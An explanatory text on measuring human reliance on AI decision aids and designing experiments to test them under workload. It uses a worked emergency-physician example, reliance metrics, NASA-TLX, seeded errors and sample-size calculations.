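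The objection is therefore a good reason not to put a prompt on every flag, but it is weaker against some other measures. Training happens before the shift, rewording a flag adds no step, and a traffic light can reduce the number of checks she needs to make. Measures that interrupt her should be rare enough that she still expects them to matter, and designers should remove prompts that people have stopped responding to.

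No trial has compared all these measures with one another, so the matches below are judgments.

| Measure | Stakes | Time available | Advisor's error rate | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | High | Several minutes per case | Moderate or high; low only if errors are very harmful | Too slow for every flag |
| Fixed wait | High | Quiet periods | Moderate or high | People turn to other work |
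| Advice on request | Low | Any | High enough that unwanted advice would mislead | People never ask |
| Question about assumptions | High | Under a minute | Low or moderate, with errors from missing facts | Becomes routine |
| Training with seeded errors | Any, especially high | Before the shift | Any, especially low, when real errors are too rare to learn from | False sense of immunity |
| Confidence colors | Medium or high | Seconds | Varies from case to case | Models share the same mistake |
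| Descriptive wording | Medium or high | Enough to choose a response | Moderate or high | Novices may not know what to do |
| Targeted bonus | Medium, with outcomes that soon become known | Enough to work alone | High in cases the advisor can identify | Less work done, and gaming |
| Workload-adjusted prompts | Mixed | Changes during the shift | Known for each kind of case | Misjudged workload |

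## Measuring reliance, checking and workload

A designer who adds a prompt or a traffic light needs to know how it changed people's decisions, and their overall accuracy can hide most of this. Suppose a physician judges whether each of 100 patients has a clot, first alone and then after seeing an AI advisor's answer. Alone she is right about 60 patients, and the advisor is right about 80. She does this on a quiet night and again on a busy evening with a comparable group of patients.

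| Who was right at first | Cases | Right in the end, quiet night | Right in the end, busy evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the advisor | 30 | 24 | 29 |
| Only the physician | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 80 |

There are only two possible answers, so when she and the advisor are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. She keeps her answer whenever the advisor agrees with it.

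On the busy evening she accepts more of the advice, good and bad. She gains five cases where only the advisor was right and loses two where only she was right. Her score rises from 77 to 80, but she catches one of the advisor's errors instead of three. If she always knew whether to believe the advisor or herself, she would score 90.

### What each rate counts

Researchers have several ways to turn such results into a measure of reliance. The table applies six of them to the same 100 cases.

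| Measure | Formula | Quiet | Busy | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases | 91% | 98% | Includes answers they already shared |
| Switch rate | Changes to the advisor's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 78% | 95% | Treats good and bad changes alike |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 85% | 95% | Includes mistakes she would have made alone |
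| Under-reliance rate | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 8% | 1% | Looks low if most cases are easy |
| Relative AI reliance | Right advice accepted after an initial error ÷ all such chances | 80% | 97% | Reaches 100% if she accepts everything |
| Relative self-reliance | Wrong advice resisted after a correct start ÷ all such chances | 30% | 10% | Reaches 100% if she rejects everything |

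The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect because it needs only the advice and the final decision. But in 60 of the 91 agreements on the quiet night, the physician had already reached the same answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement can't separate reliance from shared judgment, which is why many researchers count switches instead.

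The over-reliance rate depends heavily on the denominator. On the quiet night, the physician ends up with the advisor's wrong answer in 17 of the 20 cases where its advice was wrong, or 85%. If we leave out the ten cases she also got wrong alone, the rate is 7 in 10, or 70%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives a formula that divides the same seven cases by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 17.5%. A designer comparing over-reliance rates from two studies should first check what each study divided by.

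For estimates on a scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which the pathology experiment used:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Noisy estimates inflate the weight of advice, and it is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. An expert who starts at 20%, sees advice of 21% and ends at 25% gets a weight of 5. If the advice is exactly 20%, the weight is undefined. Removing the absolute values from the formula shows whether someone moved toward the advice or away from it, but a weight of 0.6 still doesn't show whether the move was an improvement. Raees and Papangelis print the formula upside down in their appendix, which would turn 0.6 into about 1.67.

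The last two measures in the table come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which presents them as a pair. Relative AI reliance covers the 30 cases where the advice could correct the physician, and relative self-reliance covers the ten where it could mislead her. On the busy evening, one rises and the other falls, a change hidden in the accuracy score.

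Schemmer and colleagues used both measures in an online experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which was not a significant change, and the researchers concluded that people weren't simply following more advice. That conclusion is probably too confident, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 10-point fall in people's resistance to wrong advice would also fit the data.

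*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar experiment but interprets the results more cautiously. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 points because people followed advice more often, but this increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it correctly 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them.

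Both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures depend on what the person would have answered without the advice. Researchers usually find this out by asking for an answer before showing the advice, as did 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis review. But asking for a first answer can reduce over-reliance, so these experiments may make an advisor look safer than it will be in a hospital where the advice appears immediately. Researchers can instead have comparable physicians judge the same cases without advice, though this gives only an average and doesn't show whether a particular physician would have been right about a particular patient unaided.

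The pair also leaves out the cases where the physician and the advisor agree, including the ten where both are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because nobody can tell whether she relied on the advisor or on her own judgment. But advice may do some of its harm in these cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. A physician who is wrong and unsure might have opened the chart if the advisor hadn't agreed with her.

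A gradual loss of skill would be equally hard to see. If the physician gets worse at judging clots alone, some of the ten cases where only she was right become cases where neither she nor the AI is right. Those cases no longer count towards relative self-reliance, which could stay at 30% while she catches fewer errors every year. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest testing people periodically with the AI switched off and dividing the change in their performance by the time between tests. They have tried their measures only in a simulation, but the test is simple.

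### Too much reliance or poor sorting

The physician could do badly by accepting too much advice or by accepting the wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes by comparing her with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information.

Their baseline is the better of two policies, always following the advisor (80) or always deciding alone (60). Their benchmark is the best score anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers case by case, which here is 90. Combining the physician and the advisor could therefore add at most 10 correct cases to the baseline. In the quiet session she scores 77, so she would have done better by following the advisor every time. On the busy evening she scores 80, the same as always following the advisor.

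Next they ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to accept as much advice as she did. On the quiet night the physician accepted 31 of the 40 pieces of advice she initially disagreed with. With perfect sorting, those 31 would include all 30 good ones and a single bad one, for a score of 89. The two losses are then

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at her level of acceptance) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

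discrimination loss = (best score at her level of acceptance − her score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

| | Quiet | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted, out of 40 disagreements | 31 | 38 |
| Best score at that level of acceptance | 89 | 82 |
| Her score | 77 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The ideal decision-maker would accept 30 of the 40, so on the quiet night she accepts almost exactly the right number. Telling her to be more skeptical would gain her at most one case, but better sorting could gain her 12. On the busy evening she accepts far too many, and even perfect sorting would gain her only two cases unless she also accepted fewer.

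Her smaller discrimination loss on the busy evening doesn't show that she sorted better, because someone who accepts all 40 has a loss of zero without sorting anything. A fairer comparison is with a person who accepts the same number at random. That person would average 75.5 on the quiet night and 79 on the busy evening. She beats those averages by 1.5 cases and one case, so in both sessions she was only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

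Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on it too much. People did accept more advice than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have achieved almost nothing.

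In another study, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was much better at it than they were. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, which means that even an ideal decision-maker could gain little by using the person's judgment as well as the AI's. The experiment therefore could not have shown that people and AI do better together, however good the display was.

The physician can reach the benchmark of 90 only if she can see something that distinguishes the advisor's errors from its correct answers. If four of the ten patients that only she got right look exactly like patients the advisor usually gets right, the ideal decision-maker would follow the advisor on those four, and the benchmark would fall to 86. Guo and colleagues calculate their main figures as if the right choice in each case could be known, which overstates what people could have achieved. They report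 that a more conservative estimate, which groups similar cases together, supports the same conclusions.

### When the ten cases are the expensive ones

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose the ten patients whom only the physician gets right are the ones with ulcers, who could die from a blood thinner. This wouldn't be surprising, since an unrecorded ulcer can both cause the advisor's error and make the treatment dangerous.

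When she accepts more advice on the busy evening, she makes five fewer ordinary errors but two additional dangerous ones. This increases total harm if a dangerous error is more than 2.5 times as bad as an ordinary one. The next table weights dangerous errors ten times as heavily as ordinary ones and omits the ten cases that nobody gets right, because they add the same harm every time.

| | Ordinary errors | Dangerous errors | Total harm |
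|---|---|---|---|
| With advice, quiet | 6 | 7 | 76 |
| With advice, busy | 1 | 9 | 91 |
| Always follow the advisor | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Decide alone | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The busy evening had better accuracy than the quiet night, but it now leads to more harm. The physician would do the least harm by ignoring the advisor altogether, although it is right far more often than she is. Guo and colleagues' method can account for this because it accepts any scoring rule, but the designer has to supply the losses. Agreement, switch and reliance rates don't include the losses, so a designer should at least report these rates separately for high-stakes cases.

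### Recording the checks themselves

All of these measures are based on people's answers, and the same answers can come from very different amounts of checking. On the quiet night, the physician caught three of the ten errors she could have caught. Perhaps she opened the relevant record for four patients and recognized the problem in three. On the busy evening, she caught one. If she opened only one record that evening, she had mostly stopped checking, and the remedy is fewer flags or shorter checks. If she opened four and recognized the problem in only one, she was checking as much as before but reading the records less well, and she needs clearer evidence.

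To tell these apart, a designer can calculate two rates:

checking rate = decisions with relevant evidence examined first ÷ all decisions with advice

catch rate = wrong advice rejected after a check ÷ wrong advice checked

The checking rule also requires the catch rate, which people would otherwise have to guess. The word "relevant" matters in the first formula because opening the page with the patient's pulse doesn't test whether a blood thinner is safe. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which evidence could reveal each error.

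| Sign of checking | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Records opened | Whether she opened the old letter after the flag and before the order | She may have read it an hour earlier |
| Tests ordered | Tests whose result could change the decision | Some tests are routine, and others protect her from blame |
| Time on evidence | Seconds with the relevant page on the screen | The page may stay open while she treats someone else |
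| Gaze | Whether her eyes rested on the relevant line | She can look at a line without taking it in |

None of these measures covers a conversation. Asking the patient about ulcers may be the physician's best available check, but the software will show no activity. An observer or a short interview afterward can capture it. Recording the same behavior without the advisor also helps, because physicians routinely open many records. Since advice can lead people to stop investigating, the records a physician no longer opens when she has the advisor may be the most important finding.

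Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording how often users of conversational advisors click on sources and ask follow-up questions. They argue that high reliance with little verification may indicate over-reliance even if the usual measures look fine, as they will when the advice happens to be right. Conversations also make reliance harder to define. A physician may reject an advisor's recommendation but adopt its argument about the risk of bleeding, and an agreement rate would count this as no reliance. Researchers could instead measure how much of the advisor's text appears in her notes, though she may have checked it carefully before copying it.

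*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a much fuller record, made up of keystrokes, mouse actions and screenshots. It came from 40 freelance software developers who built small web applications with AI tools of their choice, with a limit of either one hour or four. A language model divided the recording into steps and, for every step that involved AI, estimated how many steps a typical person would have needed without it. The score is the share of steps saved, so someone who took 12 steps instead of an estimated 20 scores 0.4.

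Developers with one hour averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those with four hours. The one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in 26% of their interactions, compared with 12% for the four-hour group, and rejected it less often. AI also produced a larger share of their code, 15% compared with 5%, but this difference was not significant.

Padmakumar and colleagues expect time pressure to increase reliance, so they take the higher score under the shorter time limit as evidence that the score measures reliance. Time pressure often does increase reliance, but Shaw and Nave's time limit didn't, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The score also combines different kinds of work. A developer who saves ten steps of typing would get the same score as one who skips ten steps of testing, though only the second has given up any checking. For an AI advisor in a hospital, counting skipped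 checks separately would be more useful.

The study also shows that people can rely heavily on AI without neglecting their work. Padmakumar and colleagues tested how well the developers understood their own programs, and in general those with higher reliance scores understood less. But 11 developers had fairly high reliance scores and still understood their programs well. They seem to have used the tool to learn, since five of them had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with it.

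### Why quick agreement proves little

Response times are easy to collect, but a decision made in three seconds isn't always an unchecked one. A physician who has already reached the same answer as the advisor needs only a moment to see that the two match. She may also have read the chart before the flag appeared, or recognized the pattern at a glance. Even if she did skip the check, that may have been a good use of her time if the flag was about a follow-up appointment.

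Slow agreement doesn't prove that she was careful either. She may have spent two minutes with the patient in bay 2 before clicking "accept".

Response time is informative when the designer knows the minimum time a check takes. If nobody can open and read the old letter in less than 20 seconds, a physician who accepts the flag after five seconds didn't read the letter in response to the flag. The designer can then check the log to see whether she had read it earlier. Experimenters can also insert errors on purpose, known as seeded errors. If she accepts this wrong advice as quickly as right advice, and hasn't opened the chart that plainly contradicts it, neglect becomes a much better explanation.

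### Measuring workload

To find out whether workload changes any of this, a designer has to measure workload too, and no instrument does so directly. The most common one is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. In the original version they also compare the scales in pairs and say which contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times they chose it:

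workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings. Weighted or not, the combined score can stay the same when individual ratings change. If an advisor raises a physician's time pressure rating from 40 to 80 and lowers her frustration rating from 80 to 40, the simple average doesn't change. People also fill in the questionnaire after the task, when they may remember the worst moment or the last one better than the rest.

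Researchers can also measure workload by giving people a simple extra task and seeing how much worse they do it when they are busy. Suppose the physician presses a button whenever a light comes on. If she takes 0.4 seconds when she has nothing else to do and 0.9 seconds while reading flags, the half-second difference suggests how little attention she has to spare. This measures workload as it happens, but the extra task adds to it, and she may sensibly ignore the light when a patient needs her. The result also depends on the signal. By Wickens's account, a light should compete with reading a chart more than a tone would. In a hospital, it is safer to measure something already part of the job, such as how quickly she answers routine messages.

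Pupil and heart measures don't require the person being tested to respond. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and heart rate tends to rise and become more regular. However, pupils also react to light, and the heart reacts to fear, movement and coffee. Ranes and colleagues required their 17 US Army aviators to go 16 hours without caffeine and two without nicotine before testing, partly to keep such readings steady. Few emergency departments could operate under these restrictions. The researchers recorded eye and heart data throughout but didn't analyze them in their report.

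These instruments often give results that conflict with one another or with what people do. In Padmakumar and colleagues' study, developers with one hour and developers with four gave nearly identical workload ratings (3.63 and 3.56), though the one-hour group passed more of the work to AI. This may explain the similar ratings, since people under pressure may feel no busier if they hand over enough work. The aviators' scores rose when they used more automation, but their workload ratings didn't fall.

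A workload rating can therefore fall either because the advisor has taken over work that the physician no longer needs to do, or because she has stopped doing work that she should. Only the record of checks can show which. A designer should also write down the demands on the physician, such as the number of waiting patients and interruptions per hour, because these don't depend on how anyone feels or copes.

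### Stated trust and actual use

Trust questionnaires are even easier to hand out than workload questionnaires, and designers often use them to judge whether people will rely on a system properly. Ranes and colleagues tested whether this works. Their aviators first completed a six-item questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each of four trials they completed a 12-item checklist about the automation they had just used.

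Aviators who generally trusted automation more also reported more trust after the trials. But neither trust questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they turned it on themselves or whether they followed a prompt to do so. They used the automation about as much when it was set to 70% accuracy as at 90%, even though it was wrong three times as often. They may have watched the less accurate version more closely, which the eye-tracking data might show.

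The study measured only how much people used the automation, so it can't show whether they used it at the right moments. It also had only 17 participants. With one trust score per person, a correlation in a sample that size has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. A study with 17 people would fail to detect a correlation of that size more often than not.

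Stated trust is probably related to behavior, as it was for Shaw and Nave's participants, but not closely enough to replace measuring behavior directly. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the differences between people. Behavior can also change while trust stays about the same. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighting words made people accept more of the advice that could correct them, but their average trust rating on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it. Workload, the time an advisor saves and the lack of an alternative can all lead people to use a system they don't especially trust.

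High ratings may not even be a good goal for designers. In the study with the 0.43 correlation, people who made more use of the evidence behind the advice said they relied on the AI less. If the same is true of physicians, the version with the highest ratings could be the one whose users look at the evidence least.

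## Designing an experiment that tests the advisor under load

To test whether an AI advisor still helps busy people, a designer has to make people busy and compare their decisions with and without the advisor. Suppose emergency physicians will treat simulated patients using the advisor that flags possible clots. The steps below are in order because each choice limits the later ones. For example, the number of physicians to recruit depends on how many wrong flags each will see.

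### State the decision and the losses

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision. People need to know their options, how the experimenters will score each outcome, and how likely each outcome is. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in how people use AI advice. Only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

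In the clot experiment, physicians choose whether to treat now, scan first, or wait. The designer might tell them that an ordinary error counts as 60 lost minutes and a dangerous one as 600, and that about one flag in ten is wrong. Any bonus should use the same penalties. If the designer pays for accuracy but judges physicians by total harm, those who earned the most may look careless.

The score should also reflect what physicians could have known when they decided. A physician who accepts a 6% risk of bleeding for a good reason hasn't made a mistake if the patient bleeds.

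The score should also include time. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) defines an advisor's value as the improvement in decisions minus the burden of using the advice, including the time experts spend on advice that contradicts their own judgment. Suppose that over 20 cases the advisor prevents three ordinary errors (180 minutes of loss) and saves 30 minutes of work, but causes one dangerous error (600 minutes of loss). Accuracy and speed both improve, yet the total loss rises by 390 minutes. Timing alone would be an even worse measure. As *Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out, it rewards over-trust, because people who skip checks finish sooner.

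### Choose the comparisons

The designer needs to compare the physician and advisor together with three alternatives.

| Alternative | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | Whether the advisor helps her |
| Advisor alone | Whether she adds anything to the advisor |
| Physician with a simpler aid | Whether the job needs an AI advisor |

Testing the advisor alone requires no participants, because the designer can score its recommendations on the same cases. The simpler aid could be a one-page checklist of bleeding risks. If physicians do as well with the checklist as with the advisor, the hospital can do without the AI system.

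The experiment needs a condition in which people work without the advisor, so that the benefit of right advice can be measured separately from the harm of wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed for simulated patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was unsafe for that patient. In the simpler cases, students missed it 46% of the time without alerts, 7.5% with correct alerts, and 79% when the system failed to flag it and flagged a safe drug instead. Without the no-alert condition, the results would have shown a gap of about 72 percentage points between right and wrong advice, but not that about 38 of those points were benefit from right advice and 33 were harm from wrong advice.

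Scoring the AI alone can change the conclusion just as much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial found no clear benefit from access, but because the model alone scored 92%, it also showed that physicians were leaving most of the model's advantage unused.

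*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

When an AI is much better than the person it advises, outscoring the person alone is an easy test for the two together, because even haphazard use of the AI's advice will raise her score. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with an AI, which was still below the 73% that the AI reached alone. When the same researchers used the same set-up to test bird classification, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

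The pooled results show the same split. A person and an AI together did better than either alone when the person was stronger (by 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (by 0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

Most of these experiments tested older AI systems that didn't generate text or images, and in over 95% of them the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later synthesis, covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and included 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The shortfall comes from only 54 experiments, and it drops to 0.20 without the outliers. The synthesis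 also excludes papers that haven't passed peer review, so it probably includes few studies of the newest models.

A hospital may have good reasons to keep the physician even if the advisor alone is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people can be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. The designer should therefore compare the two by total loss. In the earlier example with 100 patients, the advisor was right more often than the physician, but always following it did more than three times as much harm as ignoring it.

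The designer should also report both comparisons. If the physician and the advisor are about equally good, whichever scores higher in the experiment was probably a little lucky, so picking it as the baseline afterward makes the test slightly too hard.

One trial can supply the main comparisons. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) presents a method for trials that randomize which cases come with an AI recommendation and leave every final decision to a person. Applying it to court decisions showed that replacing the judge with a risk score or a language model would have made classification worse than leaving the judge to decide alone.

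### Set the workload

The designer should test physicians under low and high load, each with and without the advisor. Workload wasn't among the eleven features that Vaccaro and colleagues coded in 2024, so their averages can't replace this test. The figures below are invented and give the average loss per case in minutes.

| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 30 | 50 |
| Advisor alone | 40 | 40 |
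| Physician with advisor | 20 | 45 |

The physician does better with the advisor than without it under both loads. The two together also do better than the advisor alone under low load, but worse under high load, because being busy affects the physician and not the software. An experiment run only under low load would not have shown this difference.

The load should come from outside the case, so that the same case can appear in both a quiet session and a busy one. In the quiet session, the physician might see one patient at a time and have 6 minutes for each. In the busy session, she might have 3 minutes, five other patients and a stream of messages. Half the physicians should start with the busy session, because people can keep working fast after the pressure has gone.

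*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026) describes a registered trial that varies task difficulty. About 600 people in China and the United States will each do eight reasoning tasks, some easy and some difficult. Every task comes with AI advice, which is sometimes wrong. The main outcome is whether people answer correctly.

The trial can show whether the quality of the advice matters more on difficult tasks, but the analysis will need care. Suppose people working alone would get 80% of easy tasks and 50% of difficult ones right, and they follow 40% of the advice regardless of how difficult the task is or whether the advice is right.

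| | Easy tasks | Difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with right advice | 88% | 70% |
| Correct with wrong advice | 48% | 30% |
| Gap | 40 points | 40 points |

People follow the advice equally often on easier and difficult tasks, but when the advice is wrong, their accuracy is 18 points lower on the difficult ones. That drop could be mistaken for greater over-reliance. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice is the same for both kinds of task, which correctly reflects the equal reliance. A wider gap on difficult tasks would be better evidence that people rely on the advice more there.

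Cao's trial can't show whether the advice helps, because nobody does the tasks without it. It also can't separate load from difficulty. People have good reason to rely on advice when a task is difficult, because their own answers are worse, but they can still give the task their full attention. A physician with six patients may be short of attention even for an easy case.

Lyell and colleagues' experiment is closer to what a designer needs. It tested students with no advice, right advice and wrong advice on three kinds of case: a simple patient, a simple patient plus an interruption, and a complex patient with 17 pieces of information instead of six. Each student saw all nine combinations. Neither complexity nor interruptions clearly changed how often students followed wrong advice. When the alerts did not flag the unsafe drug, students missed it 79% of the time with simple patients and 75%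 with complex ones.

However, the complex patients were barely harder than the simple ones. Without alerts, students missed the unsafe drug 46% of the time with simple patients and 48% with complex ones, and Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their test. A designer can avoid this problem by first running the busy session without the advisor and making it busier until unaided decisions clearly get worse.

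Another weakness was that the interruptions appeared only when a student opened the drug reference. The researchers left cases where the student never opened it out of that part of the analysis. These made up 36 of 120 cases without alerts but only 4 of 120 with wrong alerts. If interruptions do harm mainly by stopping people from starting a check, this design would miss that harm. In the clot experiment, interruptions should arrive at set times, whatever the physician is doing.

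The advisor can also add to the load. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read computer code with or without AI help while also responding to a simple signal. Those with AI help responded to the signal more slowly, which suggests a higher workload. The designer should therefore measure workload in every condition, but shouldn't equalize it by making the task easier for the physicians with the advisor, because any extra work the advisor creates is part of its effect.

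### Choose the errors

An experiment that tests whether physicians catch wrong advice has to include some wrong advice, and people change their behavior once they notice errors. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites research in which people who had seen the system make errors during training later checked it more. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports an experiment in which people searched images for target letters with the help of boxes drawn by a simulated model. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter.

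Physicians who see an advisor err in 30% of experimental cases will be on their guard, so the advisor may look safer than it would in a hospital, where it errs in 2% of cases. But at a realistic error rate, they may see too few errors for the designer to measure anything. The table shows how many cases a physician has to judge, on average, to see four wrong flags.

| Share of flags that are wrong | Cases needed | Time at 3 minutes per case |
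|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 10 hours |
| 5% | 80 | 4 hours |
| 10% | 40 | 2 hours |
| 30% | about 13 | 40 minutes |

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues chose a high error rate for the experiment with radiologists described earlier (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). They made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, but started with a run of good advice. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

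| Experience | Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists performed this badly even though nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. If errors had been rarer, the radiologists would probably have caught an even smaller share of them. The result for the very experienced group is based on five people, with a margin of error of about 11 points. That is precise enough to show that this group resisted wrong advice better than the others, but not how much better.

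Nobody rated these mammograms without advice, so the fall from 82% to 46% combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. A pilot study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* can separate the two. Ten readers judged mammograms alone, then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that made its own mistakes. Working alone, a typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the tool missed, but only 39% when using the tool. All the readers worked alone first, so something else may also have changed between rounds. The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, so errors were still common.

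A designer can limit how much physicians learn from the advisor's errors by spacing them out. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Right after an obvious failure, they fixed 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. These samples are small, but they suggest that people scrutinize an error unusually closely when it immediately follows another. The designer should also report results for the first wrong flag separately, because no earlier error has put physicians on guard.

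The results also depend on how obvious the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off, and 55% of those four points off. An experimenter could therefore nearly double the catch rate by planting bigger errors. A safer design copies mistakes the advisor has actually made, in roughly the same mix. Each case should also come with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so that the wrong advice isn't concentrated in the hardest cases.

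After the experiment, the designer can adjust the results to a realistic rate of wrong advice. In Lyell and colleagues' simpler cases, students missed 7.5% of unsafe drugs when the advice was right and 79% when it was wrong. If the advice were wrong only 5% of the time, they would miss about 11% overall (0.95 × 7.5% + 0.05 × 79%). This assumes that people catch rare errors as often as common ones, but they probably catch them less often. Even if students missed every unsafe drug when the advice was wrong, the overall figure would rise only to about 12%. The adjusted average is therefore fairly reliable, but the estimated miss rate when the advice is wrong is much less so.

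### Work out the sample size

Suppose the physicians catch 60% of wrong flags on a quiet night, and the designer wants to be able to detect a fall to 45% on a busy evening. The usual standards are an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. These standards supply the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula:

wrong flags per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

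This assumes that each wrong flag goes to a different physician. If each physician sees four, the experiment learns less from each flag, because a careful physician tends to catch several and a careless one to miss several. With a correlation of 0.2 between one physician's responses, the number rises to

170 × (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2) = 272

That is 68 physicians per condition, or 136 in total if each works under only one load. If each works under both, 68 in total are enough even if physicians' catch rates on the quiet night are unrelated to their rates on the busy evening. About 34 are enough if a physician's responses are as closely related across the two sessions as within one.

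Showing each physician fewer wrong flags takes more physicians but fewer cases in total. If 5% of flags are wrong, 68 physicians who see four wrong flags each together judge 5,440 cases per condition. With one wrong flag each, 170 physicians judge only 3,400, and none has learned from an earlier error. A designer with access to many physicians should choose the second option. One who can recruit only a few specialists will have to accept longer sessions or a higher error rate.

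These numbers are enough to test whether load makes physicians catch fewer wrong flags. Testing whether the advisor's benefit changes with load takes far more cases, because it compares one difference with another. Detecting a 15-point change in the benefit takes about 340 cases in each of four groups (with and without the advisor, under low and high load). That is four times the original total, before adjusting for each physician judging several cases. Detecting a change half that size would again take four times as many cases.

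A trial large enough to detect whether AI advice improves accuracy may be too small to detect whether that benefit depends on the stakes. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) describes a registered trial in which 400 participants count objects in pictures under time pressure, with and without AI advice that is right two thirds of the time. The researchers calculate that the trial can detect a change in accuracy of 1.9 percentage points between the two conditions. But each participant also faces one of three penalties for wrong answers, with about 133 people at each level. On the same assumptions, the trial could reliably detect a difference in the AI's benefit between two penalty levels only if that difference were at least about 4.7 points.

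### Register the analysis

Before recruiting anyone, the designer should publish the main outcome, the deciding comparison, the losses, the sample size and the rules for excluding people. Otherwise the designer may be tempted to look at accuracy, speed, over-reliance and workload and report whichever came out best. For the clot advisor, the main outcome could be the average loss per case under high load, with the rates of reliance and checking as secondary outcomes. The analysis also has to treat decisions by the same physician as related.

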